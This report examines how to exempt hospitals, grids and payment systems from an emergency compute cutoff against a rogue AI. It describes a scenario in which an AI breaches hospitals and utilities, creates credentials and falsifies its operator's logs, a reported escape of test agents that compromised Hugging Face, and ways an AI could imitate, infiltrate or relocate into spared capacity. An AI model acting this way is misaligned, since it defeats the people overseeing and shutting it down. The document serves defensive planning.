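# Exempting essential services from an emergency AI compute cutoff, and the risk that a rogue AI shelters in the exemption

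## Cutting off computing power to stop a rogue AI, and why some would be spared

Compute denial means stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system by cutting off its access to chips, cloud accounts, data centres, network links or electricity. Researchers and lawmakers discuss it as a late resort against a rogue AI, a system that acts outside its operators' control and against their intentions. Hospitals, power grids and payment systems depend on the same kinds of machines, sometimes in the same buildings, so anyone planning a cutoff has to decide which services to exempt. However, the rogue AI could survive on machines left running for those services.

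Suppose a rogue AI is running on rented machines in one cloud region, a group of nearby data centres that a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out as a single location. A hospital group keeps its patient records in the same region. If the authorities make the provider switch off the whole region, the AI stops running there, but doctors can no longer look up patients' allergies or which drugs the night shift gave. If the authorities spare the machines that hold the records, doctors can still use the records, but somebody has to make sure that the AI is not on those machines, cannot get onto them and cannot pass for the records system, and there may be no time to check.

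That case is invented, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, works through a scenario that is worse in one respect. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their machines. Over several weeks the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and creates extra login credentials for itself. It also extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The firm doesn't notice because the AI is feeding it falsified logs. This is worse than an AI merely running alongside a hospital's systems, because it already has a way into them.

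### What there is to switch off

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Running a trained model to answer questions or take actions is called inference. Large models do this on accelerator chips, which are processors built to carry out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. A workload is a program or set of programs, with its data, running on particular machines for a particular purpose. A single server can hold both the hospital's records system and the rogue AI, which are separate workloads. A protected workload is one that the authorities allow to keep running because people depend on it. Spared capacity is all the processors, memory, storage and network links that stay on because of exemptions.

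Running an AI model takes far less computing power than training one. Colgan and colleagues conclude that a dangerous system could run at many sites that could never have trained it, and that these sites are smaller and harder to spot. Computing power exempted from a cutoff might likewise be enough to run a leading model, even if it is far too little to train one.

Loss of control, the event that would set off a cutoff, has no settled definition. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) includes any case in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. Colgan and colleagues use another RAND definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. They distinguish this from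 misuse and ordinary breakdowns, because in both cases the authorities can order an owner to act. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) includes only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

How much collateral damage seems tolerable depends on the scenario being planned for. Someone who plans only for near-extinction may accept hospitals losing their computing power. Colgan and colleagues have in mind a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, and cutting off hospitals to stop it would be very hard to defend.

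### From one login to the power grid

The narrowest tools stop a single piece of AI activity. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) or, in an emergency, a whole company account. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would require AI accelerator chips to have a valid licence to run, so withdrawing the licence would stop them. Colgan and colleagues rank the broader responses on a six-rung ladder, with cutting the power at the top because it is the most costly and least precise.

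| Rung | Measure | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or no human watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary network disconnection, revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
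| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operators | Many private parties own the paths, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computing abroad |

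The sixth rung matters only if the others have failed. Colgan and colleagues list four ways this could happen: the developer will not act, the developer cannot act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people cannot agree in time that control is gone. A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people involved, and Colgan and colleagues describe the combination as what a hostile system would try to arrange. Multiplying four small probabilities together would therefore understate the risk.

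Cutting off a rogue AI's computing power requires finding the machines it runs on, which can be difficult even after its attack has been stopped. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from; OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

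Backup generators can keep a data centre running after its grid electricity is cut, even though cutting the electricity seems to be the one measure that no software could get round. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Many data centres can switch to backup power at once. According to PJM, the grid operator in Virginia, a mechanical failure took a high-voltage line there out of service on the morning of July 22, 2026. Data centres responded by disconnecting from the grid and switching to backup generation, which raised the grid voltage and caused a second group to disconnect. In all, about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid without warning. PJM lists similar events of about 1,500 megawatts each in July 2024 and February 2025. Data-centre owners told NERC, the North American body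 that sets grid reliability standards, that they had moved to backup power in the July 2024 event in response to a grid disturbance, according to its *Incident Review Large Load Loss*.

Data centres can also run on backup power for several days, as they did after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's newsletter piece *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*, which cites Virginia's environment department. None of these episodes was an attempt to shut down computing, but the same generators would start if the power were cut deliberately. Backup power therefore amounts to an unplanned exemption. It would keep both a hospital's records and a rogue AI running until the fuel ran out or someone went in and turned the generators off.

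Sources disagree somewhat about how hard a cutoff would be, mostly because some assess the engineering and others the law. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls shutting down data centres relatively straightforward technically if the AI is only in data centres, but much more difficult once it has spread to personal computers. Colgan and colleagues, who examine legal authority, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally cut the power quickly, and that if private firms do not act, the realistic route is through the courts. They add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than anyone can detect it and issue an order.

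### Blunter measures need more exemptions

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0 covers targeted measures, up to and including the shutdown of a single facility. Class 1 begins when authorities substantially restrict critical infrastructure by shutting down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, severing networks, or disabling robots. Compute denial belongs to this class. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and production on a wide scale. It would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, and he reserves it for preventing something worse. Because the class depends on the extent of the disruption, the sixth rung of the ladder, cutting power, can range from Class 0 for one building to Class 2 for a country.

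A wider cutoff also needs more exemptions. Revoking one agent's credentials affects only the customer who was using it. Stopping a model affects everybody who relies on it, though only a few of them will be running something that lives depend on. Closing a data center takes down every tenant in it. Closing a cloud region does the same across many data centers, and also takes down services elsewhere that turn out to depend on them. At that scale, the list of services worth sparing is long, and nobody may have a complete copy.

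The number of exemptions needed may rise suddenly. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident that extends beyond one data centre will usually involve many copies of an AI or many cooperating agents, so authorities are unlikely to close just two or three sites. If he is right, they would go from needing almost no exemptions to needing a great many at once, and would probably have to decide on them in a hurry.

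A measure can also affect more people than intended. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. The order in substance let Americans keep using them, but Anthropic had no way to separate its users by nationality, as Perez recounts, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access did not return until July 1. This was an export-control order and involved no rogue AI, but the same problem applies to a compute cutoff, because an exemption for hospitals does little good if the cloud provider cannot tell which of its machines are doing a hospital's work.

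### The case for sparing services, and the case against

The basic argument for exemptions is that cutting off essential services hurts people. Gruetzemacher expects that digital disruption lasting days could cause severe supply-chain shocks or breakdown, regionally or worldwide. He concedes that nothing comparable has happened before, so this is a projection. A cutoff would also hamper the response to the AI somewhat. Vermeer, discussing the far more violent option of detonating nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, warns against crippling the computing, communications and power that humans might need to fight the AI. That warning also applies to a regional cutoff, though with less force, because the people coordinating the response would be using computers too.

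A second argument concerns the people who give the order. Gruetzemacher reasons that leaders who expect an emergency shutdown to do manageable harm are more likely to authorise one when it is necessary. He also proposes a rough rule: the damage that justifies a class of measures should be of the same order as the damage the measures would do. Follow that through for exemptions. If sparing hospitals and payment systems halves the damage of a regional cutoff, it also roughly halves the threat that leaders must see before the cutoff makes sense, and they can act earlier, perhaps while the AI is still in one place. It would soften the cost of a false trigger too, a cutoff ordered when there was no rogue AI or none that required it. (A full weighing would have to subtract whatever the exemption lets the AI keep.)

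Gruetzemacher bases this argument on how decision-makers ought to behave and offers no record of how they have behaved. He also recommends preparations such as food supply, medicine supply chains and spare power infrastructure, not exemptions. Stored food and exemptions both make a shutdown easier to bear, but exemptions do so by leaving on computers that a rogue AI could run on.

Opponents of exemptions can argue that every exception leaves a gap in containment, and that the AI needs only one it can use. Gruetzemacher himself wants automatic circuit breakers, pre-set mechanisms that disconnect systems when something goes wrong, to disconnect by default if anything compromises the breaker. An exemption instead keeps whatever it covers connected by default. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) makes it a safety requirement that an AI's deployment must never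 create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise counts essential services that depend on continued operation among the conditions that make a simple off switch unreliable. On this view, a standing exemption formally accepts a dependency that engineers should have removed.

A rogue AI could exploit the exemption in three ways. It could pass off its own workload as a protected one (imitation), act from inside a protected system (intrusion), or move its copies or activity into spared capacity before or during the cutoff (relocation). The agent in the scenario from Colgan and colleagues has logins at hospitals and utilities, so it would already have what it needed for intrusion.

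The strength of the objection depends on what containment has to achieve. If the aim is to erase every copy of the AI, any exemption is a serious problem. Gruetzemacher would let the AI survive the first phase of a response in a contained state, provided it can no longer operate freely, and leave eradication for later. By that standard, an exemption is tolerable if an AI hiding in the spared capacity could do very little. But he also imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and leaves behind a small program to monitor the news and restart it once the authorities relax. Such a program could keep running on spared capacity that has an internet connection.

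As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a study devoted to exemptions from a compute cutoff. Gruetzemacher calls the management of such incidents a "nascent research area", with the most relevant papers appearing within about a year of his own. Vermeer deliberately leaves out localised measures such as cutting power to data centres. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the US Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry the decision out. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, describe what such a switch would shut off as "dangerously unclear". Perez examined forty AI governance instruments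 from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in seven of them but no complete account of what a stop must preserve. Most claims about exemptions therefore have to be inferred from neighbouring subjects such as outages, computer security and the incidents of 2026.

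## Which services would have to be spared, and what they depend on

Britain already has a scheme for deciding which places keep their electricity during a shortage, and its test adapts fairly well to computing. Under the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), network companies would respond to a long shortage by cutting customers off in three-hour turns, while trying to keep designated "protected sites" connected throughout.

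Whether a site qualifies depends mainly on how much harm losing power would do, and how soon. The first tier covers sites where an outage would soon put lives at risk and nobody could reasonably prevent that danger, such as hospitals with emergency departments or intensive care units. The second covers sites where an outage would seriously harm public health, essential services or national security for an unacceptably long time, such as fire control rooms, water works and nationally important financial services. Factories can qualify for a third tier if repeated cuts would badly damage their equipment or if they would need more than 12 hours to restart. Power stations and gas terminals rank above all of these, because losing them would make the shortage worse.

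A similar test for computing would exempt a workload if stopping it would seriously harm people before the cutoff ended and they had no adequate way to manage without it. A hospital's allergy records could qualify even if the cutoff lasted only minutes. Its payroll system wouldn't qualify in a two-day cutoff but might in a two-month one, because nurses eventually stop coming to work if they aren't paid. Officials who expect a short cutoff can therefore exempt fewer workloads.

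### What counts as the hospital

This definition protects only a function, not a whole organisation or building. Similarly, during an electricity shortage, each protected site in Britain must reduce its use to what its critical function needs, as far as is reasonably practicable, and keep records for officials to inspect.

The best available measure of how much hospital computing might pass the test comes from the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that watches computers for attacks. Windows machines that installed the update crashed, and somebody had to repair each one by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, could measure the effect because they already had a project to detect ransomware attacks on hospitals from the outside.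 They had data on 2,232 US hospitals that use Epic's records software. Every three hours their scanner checked which of the hospitals' internet addresses responded, and a second program checked the interfaces through which other software requests patient data. They counted a hospital as disrupted if its number of responding addresses moved at least two standard deviations from its recent baseline, or if its data interface stopped responding.

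They found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34 per cent. Four researchers then looked at 1,098 affected services to work out what each was for. They classed 239 of them (about 22 per cent) as patient-facing, including fetal monitoring, scan viewers and the portals where staff read patients' records. Another 169 supported operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. A further 631 either had no bearing on patients, as with some donation pages and alumni sites, or could not be identified.

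An exemption for "the hospital" could therefore keep several times as many services running as its patients urgently need. This estimate is rough because Tully and colleagues counted services, not processors, and some of the services they couldn't identify may be clinical. They also couldn't see systems with no connection to the public internet, or confirm that an unresponsive portal actually kept a doctor from working.

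The operational services are the hardest to classify. A ward can probably manage without its scheduling system for an afternoon, but after a week it may have trouble finding enough nurses. Cyberattacks may be a better comparison for a long cutoff than the CrowdStrike failure, which was short. Of the services with a measured recovery from that failure, 58 per cent came back within six hours and about 8 per cent took more than 48. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average time that hospitals spend on fallback procedures after a successful cyberattack at more than 24 days.

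### Ordinary computers, AI chips and particular models

A protected workload may need ordinary processors, AI accelerators or one particular AI model. A records database needs only ordinary processors. A hospital that uses AI to flag possible strokes on brain scans may also need accelerators, but it could use any model capable of the task. A security team that has built its tools around one company's model needs that model, or enough time to switch to another.

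Authorities could cut off accelerators and leave ordinary processors alone. The records database would then keep running without an exemption, as long as nothing it depended on needed an accelerator.

Most life-critical functions probably need only ordinary computing. The patient-facing services that failed in the CrowdStrike outage were mostly portals, imaging platforms, monitors and document transfers, and hospitals had such software long before large AI models existed. Banks and grid operators also ran payments and power networks by computer for decades without these models. But this is an inference from what the systems do. There seem to be no good measurements of how much hospitals, grid control rooms and payment networks have relied on AI in 2025 and 2026, and their reliance may be changing quickly.

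The closest thing to a test of dependence on a particular model came in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's order. Both products used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and took effect immediately. People defending others' networks at first lost access to the model along with everyone else.

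Customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which the order didn't cover. One of them, Opus 4.8, was already handling the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

An exemption came two weeks later, on June 26, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Semafor put the number at more than 100 institutions, including major corporations and government agencies, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity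 AI model*. Fable 5's users had to wait until the government lifted the controls altogether.

This is only weak evidence that essential services can manage without a particular model. Anthropic had released both products on June 9 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so customers had three days to become dependent on them, although some organisations had been using an earlier Mythos model since April. A hospital that had relied on one model for two years would find it harder to give up. Customers could also switch to other models, but a regional cutoff of accelerators could remove those at the same time.

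Cyber defenders and infrastructure providers regained access first, which is more worrying for a compute cutoff. They have a strong claim to an exemption, and the version they got back had fewer safeguards. If a rogue AI were a copy of the model that such defenders use, sparing their access would leave that model running. Anyone planning exemptions would want the defenders to have a different model ready.

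### Following one hospital's dependencies

Suppose a doctor in the hospital group with cloud-based records wants to check whether a patient is allergic to penicillin. The lookup takes a few seconds, but it depends on many systems working.

| What the doctor needs | What provides it | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's record | The records application and its database | Other hospitals and clinics in the group |
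| A way to log in | An identity service, which checks who users are and what they may see | Often thousands of other organisations |
| Machines to run the application | The cloud region, with its storage, internal address lookup and management software | Every customer in the region, and some outside it |
| A connection to those machines | Telecoms carriers and internet exchanges | Homes, businesses and emergency services |
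| Electricity at both ends | The power grid, with generators as backup | Everyone connected to the grid |

If any of these fails, the doctor can't see the allergy unless there is a copy in the hospital. Only the first row belongs mostly to the hospital group. Sparing the records means sparing the login service, the cloud provider's management software and the carriers' networks, which also serve thousands of organisations that nobody has decided to protect.

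Such dependencies can reach far. In October 2025, a fault in the address lookup for one database service in Amazon's northern Virginia region disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of a day.

Some dependencies are easy to miss. A hospital manager listing essential systems could easily have left out Falcon because it isn't used to treat patients, yet its failure took down monitors and records. Several of the largest laboratory companies in the United States also had delays or couldn't process results that day, according to Tully and colleagues, so a hospital whose own computers were working might still have been waiting for blood tests. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the point that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Hospitals that all use the same login service may therefore be less useful as backups for each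 other than they appear.

The British electricity code covers part of this problem under the term "associated load", which means electricity that reaches an unprotected site because the site shares a circuit with a protected one and engineers cannot isolate it. The UK Government normally allows only a marginal amount. If protecting a site would keep too many neighbours connected, the network company tells the owner to pay for a dedicated circuit or to install a generator.

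A hospital's records in an ordinary cloud region would fail that test badly, because the hospital shares the region with many other customers. The equivalent of a dedicated circuit would be separate machines with their own login service and network links. The hospital would have to set them up before the emergency.

The code's current edition also protects data centres that are vital to essential services. This makes sense in a power shortage, when the worst a non-essential tenant of such a data centre can do is use electricity that someone else needs, but in a compute cutoff that tenant could be the rogue AI.

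### The gas wells missing from the Texas lists

Services on a protected list can lose some of their protection if the list omits something they depend on. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled so many Texas power stations that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, ordered power cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts to stop the grid from collapsing. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power at some point, and at least 210 people died during the cold spell. Most of the deaths were connected to the outages, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability body NERC.

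The utilities that carried out the cuts had plans to spare critical customers such as hospitals and police stations. But most of the gas production and processing facilities the inquiry surveyed were not on the critical lists or otherwise protected. Utilities cut power to some of them, which reduced the gas supply and left gas-fired power stations with less fuel when Texas was already short of electricity. ERCOT had not anticipated this, partly because it orders cuts but doesn't choose which circuits to switch off.

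The form for requesting critical status may explain some of the gap. It stated that it did not apply to "field services", which could have discouraged gas producers from applying, even for important sites.

The omission made the crisis worse but did not start it, and how much worse is uncertain. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), which gives the inquiry's preliminary findings, notes that 60 per cent of the generating units with gas supply problems had already suffered outages, reduced output or failed starts by February 14, before any utility had cut off customers. Frozen equipment caused more generator failures than fuel problems did. Storm damage and the utilities' cuts were both taking power from gas facilities at the same time, and investigators couldn't separate the two effects because so many of the facilities were unlisted. Gas pipelines had little trouble,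 mostly because they had backup power.

A compute cutoff could produce a similar loop. Suppose officials spare a grid operator's control software but switch off the cloud region that hosts the identity service its engineers use to log in. If the engineers then can't manage a fault on the grid, the power may fail at hospitals that officials had exempted. This could happen without anyone making a foolish decision, if each person knew only about their own part of the chain, as ERCOT and the utilities did.

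Asking essential service providers what they depend on helps, if somebody knows which providers to ask. In a neighbouring grid region, two transmission operators contacted gas companies during the emergency and either spared their circuits or confirmed that the sites had their own generators. Cloud providers could do the same with hospitals, but they would have to reach far more customers, and those customers may not know which services their suppliers use.

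A list of exempt organisations can also miss people who depend on the same service elsewhere. In Britain, organisations have to apply for protection from power cuts. National Grid's *Rota load disconnections* says that households on the Priority Services Register, a support scheme for vulnerable customers, would still lose power when their turn came. Yet someone on a breathing machine at home needs electricity as urgently as a patient on a ward. Likewise, a list of exempt hospitals may not include the cloud service that tracks readings from patients' heart monitors at home.

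### Why the lists get longer

The obvious remedy for a missing dependency is to add it to the list once officials find it. Texas passed a law in June 2021 that requires officials to map the electricity supply chain every year and tells regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. The rules could cover production, processing, pipelines and related water disposal. The revised application form includes saltwater disposal wells. There is good reason to include them, because gas producers use them to get rid of the water that comes up with the gas, but someone drawing up a list of essential services from scratch would be unlikely to think of them.

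Britain's list of eligible services has also grown, from 14 entries in an earlier edition of the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* to 17 in the 2026 edition, even though the new list combines airports, railways and ports into one entry. The additions include data centres, prisons, nuclear fuel manufacturers and chemical suppliers. The earlier rules generally excluded sites with their own standby generators, although nationally or regionally vital services could ask for an exception. A site can now qualify if its generator alone can't keep the essential service going.

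The new edition is stricter in other ways. Hospitals and most other applicants need a letter of support from a government department, and the entry for food sites no longer mentions storage. Network companies check every two years that a site still qualifies and remove it if they can't confirm its details. A longer list of categories therefore doesn't have to mean more sites or more electricity. Britain's experience suggests that officials can limit the growth by making each applicant justify its place and letting old entries expire.

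Protection has also spread from slow procedures to faster ones. The code gives network companies up to 24 hours to start the rota, and a quicker version needs at least eight hours' warning. Sudden emergencies fall under separate rules. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, says that when the grid operator needed to shed 20 to 40 per cent of demand, those rules left too little time to use the code's pre-arranged groups of customers, so critical sites went unprotected even where sparing them was technically possible. Utility Week reports that the regulator Ofgem has since let network companies exclude hospitals, railways and other protected sites from the second round of such cuts. A compute cutoff may have to happen faster than any of these procedures, so an exemption list will help only if operators have already worked out which machines to leave on.

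Lengthening the list of exemptions does harm in both power outages and compute cutoffs, but to different people. In Texas, operators had to keep critical customers connected and also hold back circuits carrying at least 25 per cent of demand for automatic emergency cuts. With so much off limits, they struggled to rotate the outages among everyone else. Customers who lose power for longer have a clear reason to object when another site joins the list. In a compute cutoff, exempting another service takes nothing away from the services that aren't exempt. It slightly increases the spared capacity, and the added risk from a hidden AI falls on everybody, so few people have much reason to argue against any single addition.

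## How an exemption can be granted: by place, by operator or by workload

Once officials agree to keep a hospital's records system on, someone has to write an instruction that a technician or a cloud provider's software can follow. The instruction can exempt a place, an operator or a workload.

An exemption by place keeps everything running at a listed site, which might be a hospital's server room, a data centre or a whole cloud region. An exemption by operator keeps everything in a listed organisation's accounts running, wherever the machines are. An exemption by workload keeps running only software whose identity has been verified, normally through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded.

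| | By place | By operator | By workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A government or regulator lists sites | A government lists organisations, and cloud providers match them to accounts | An approving body accepts particular versions of software, and machines apply the rule |
| What they check | The address | Who holds the account | Which software the machine has loaded |
| Speed in an emergency | Minutes, if the list exists | Hours, or longer if the provider can't match names to accounts | Seconds per machine, after months of preparation |
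| What else stays on | Every other tenant of the site | Everything else in the account | Whatever the approved software needs in order to run |

The speeds are estimates, since no government seems to have tried any of this in a compute cutoff.

Britain's electricity code grants exemptions by place. This is the easiest form to carry out because an engineer only has to leave a building alone, but it still requires a list of buildings. Under a bill now before the UK Parliament, the communications regulator Ofcom would oversee data centres with a rated load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. A hospital's server room would usually be much too small to appear on a list based on those thresholds.

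The same bill may offer a better model for listing operators. Government amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let ministers give security orders to organisations that they name in regulations. To qualify, an organisation must carry on an activity that a minister considers essential to the economy or "the day-to-day functioning of society", or supply something whose loss would put such an activity at risk of disruption. The supplier provision could cover the company that runs a hospital's login service. In urgent cases ministers could name organisations immediately, but the regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approved them. Although these powers are for giving orders to operators rather than exempting them, an exemption scheme could borrow both the definition and the expiry date.

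An exemption by workload needs the most preparation. The approving body must keep an exact record of the genuine software and update that record whenever the hospital updates the software.

### One hospital on a shared server

A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which share its processors and memory but behave like separate computers. Suppose one server runs four. A hospital rents two, one for patient records and one for payroll. An online shop rents the third, and a rogue AI is running on the fourth, under an account it opened with stolen payment details.

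Exempting by place can't separate the hospital from the AI. All four stop unless officials exempt the data centre, in which case all four keep running, as does everything on the thousands of other servers in the building.

If officials exempt the hospital as an operator, the provider can leave the hospital's two virtual machines on and stop the shop and the AI. The server and the provider's management software also have to keep running, so the provider needs an exemption too. An exemption by operator can also miss systems the hospital depends on. Hospitals often pay a software company to host their records, and the account may then be in the name of that company, which won't be on a list of hospitals. Adding the software company would also exempt everything it runs for its other customers.

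An exemption by workload would spare only the records database and the systems it depends on. Payroll would stop, which matters only in a long cutoff. The database could stop as well if the hospital had installed an urgent security fix the night before and the approving body hadn't yet recorded the new version. Hospitals would then have a reason to delay security fixes, which would make their computers easier for a rogue AI to break into.

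Narrower exemptions leave less compute running, but they only work if the authority has prepared for them. An authority that hasn't prepared can still leave a whole building on at short notice, but it can't recognise a database that nobody has enrolled.

Checking who holds an account can also miss a rogue AI. In the scenario Colgan and colleagues describe, the agent creates its extra credentials under its operator's verified billing relationship. The name and payments are genuine, so a provider that checked only those would find nothing wrong.

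### Wrongly cutting and wrongly sparing

Any of these rules can wrongly cut off a protected workload or wrongly spare a rogue one. Which error is more common depends largely on the default for workloads that nobody has classified. A default of off stops everything that is not on a list, while a default of on stops only what somebody suspects.

In a hypothetical example of the tradeoff, a cloud region runs 10,000 workloads, of which 300 qualify for protection and five belong to a rogue AI. Officials have listed 285 of the 300. If the cutoff stops every unlisted workload, it will stop the 15 they left out, along with 9,695 ordinary workloads that are not urgently needed but that many people will miss. It will also stop the five rogue workloads, except any that have got onto the list.

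If workloads stay on by default, the result depends on how accurately investigators identify the rogue ones. Suppose they find four of the five rogue workloads and wrongly suspect one per cent of the rest. They would cut off three protected workloads instead of 15, and about 97 ordinary ones instead of 9,695. But one rogue workload would still be running, and if it can copy itself, stopping the other four may achieve very little.

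Investigators may be too slow for a cutoff that leaves machines on unless they are suspected. OpenAI took four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a cutoff aimed only at suspects would have left OpenAI's machines running during that time.

People also notice a wrongful cutoff sooner than a wrongful exemption. A hospital that loses access to its records will call someone within minutes, and the error may last only an hour if the provider has staff who can check the claim and restore the service. A rogue AI that officials have wrongly spared has strong reason to conceal the mistake. This favours making cutoff the default, provided that the hospital knows whom to call and can manage on paper until someone answers. Even then, an hour is too long for patients who need urgent treatment that depends on the service.

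Officials could also set different defaults for different hardware, such as off for accelerators and on for ordinary processors. How safe that is depends on what a rogue AI could do with ordinary processors.

An exemption by workload leaves less choice about the default. It only makes sense if software is shut off by default, because requiring proof of identity accomplishes nothing if software without that proof keeps running.

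### Chip licences that run out

Chips could also be built to stay off by default. The Center for a New American Security proposed one such design, based on licences, in 2024. Designs of this kind generally give each chip its own identity and a small protected component that checks licences. An authority issues a licence by signing a short message with a key that only it holds. The licence permits that chip to run for a certain time or number of calculations. The chip checks the signature and counts down. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or slows drastically until it receives a new one.

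In a cutoff, the authority would stop renewing licences for all accelerators except the hospital's. It would not need to find the rogue AI's chips or send them anything, which is an advantage over every measure that begins with locating the machines. Each exemption would expire unless the authority renewed it.

How quickly this works depends on how long each licence lasts. Suppose licences last seven days and chips renew at times spread evenly through the week. After renewals stop, the average chip runs for three and a half days, and about 86 per cent of chips are still running after one day. Six-hour licences would stop every chip within six hours, but a fault that kept the licensing service down for six hours would then also stop every hospital accelerator in the country, even if there were no rogue AI.

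Giving hospitals longer licences than everyone else would protect them from such faults, but it would also let a rogue AI know in advance which chips will run longest.

A basic licence of this kind lets a chip run any workload. Once the authority renews the licence for a hospital's accelerator, that accelerator could run a rogue AI as easily as it processes brain scans. In practice the licence is an exemption by place or by operator, unless the designers also tie renewal to attestation. Licences would not restrict ordinary processors, or accelerators already sold without the mechanism. If the cutoff severs the hospital's network connection, staff would also need another way to enter the renewed licence, such as a code delivered by hand.

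In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, publicly opposed building kill switches into its products, arguing that hackers and hostile states could exploit them. The risk is serious here, because anyone who stole a signing key could renew a rogue AI's licence or possibly forge exemptions in bulk.

No country appears to have made such licences compulsory. The debate in Washington in 2025 and 2026 was mostly about exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not a licence to keep operating. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress that month for stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill. Export controls determine who can buy a chip, but they provide no way to switch off a chip already installed in a US data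 centre, or to keep it running.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would spare

Lawmakers have so far written mostly about switching off models and data centres, and very little about what should stay on. The most developed American text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026. It would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop their models from answering requests, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the models down.

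The bill doesn't list protected workloads, and it mostly doesn't need to. It covers only AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A hospital's records database is not such a system, so no order under the bill could switch it off. An order would affect the hospital only if it used the AI system being shut off. A provision headed "Exemption" excuses organisations that offer their AI solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

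When the Department of Homeland Security writes the rules, it would have to consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider a graduated set of responses, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version. This is often better than an exemption, because a hospital can keep its service while the suspect model is shut down. It requires a working backup, which the bill would not require hospitals to have.

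The part on emergency orders is less detailed. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident", and so to the danger from the AI. That part doesn't expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm the order itself might do, although a careful secretary probably would, and the rules would already have set out some gentler options. The company has to notify users of the order only "to the extent practicable", and the bill sets no minimum notice period before the model is switched off.

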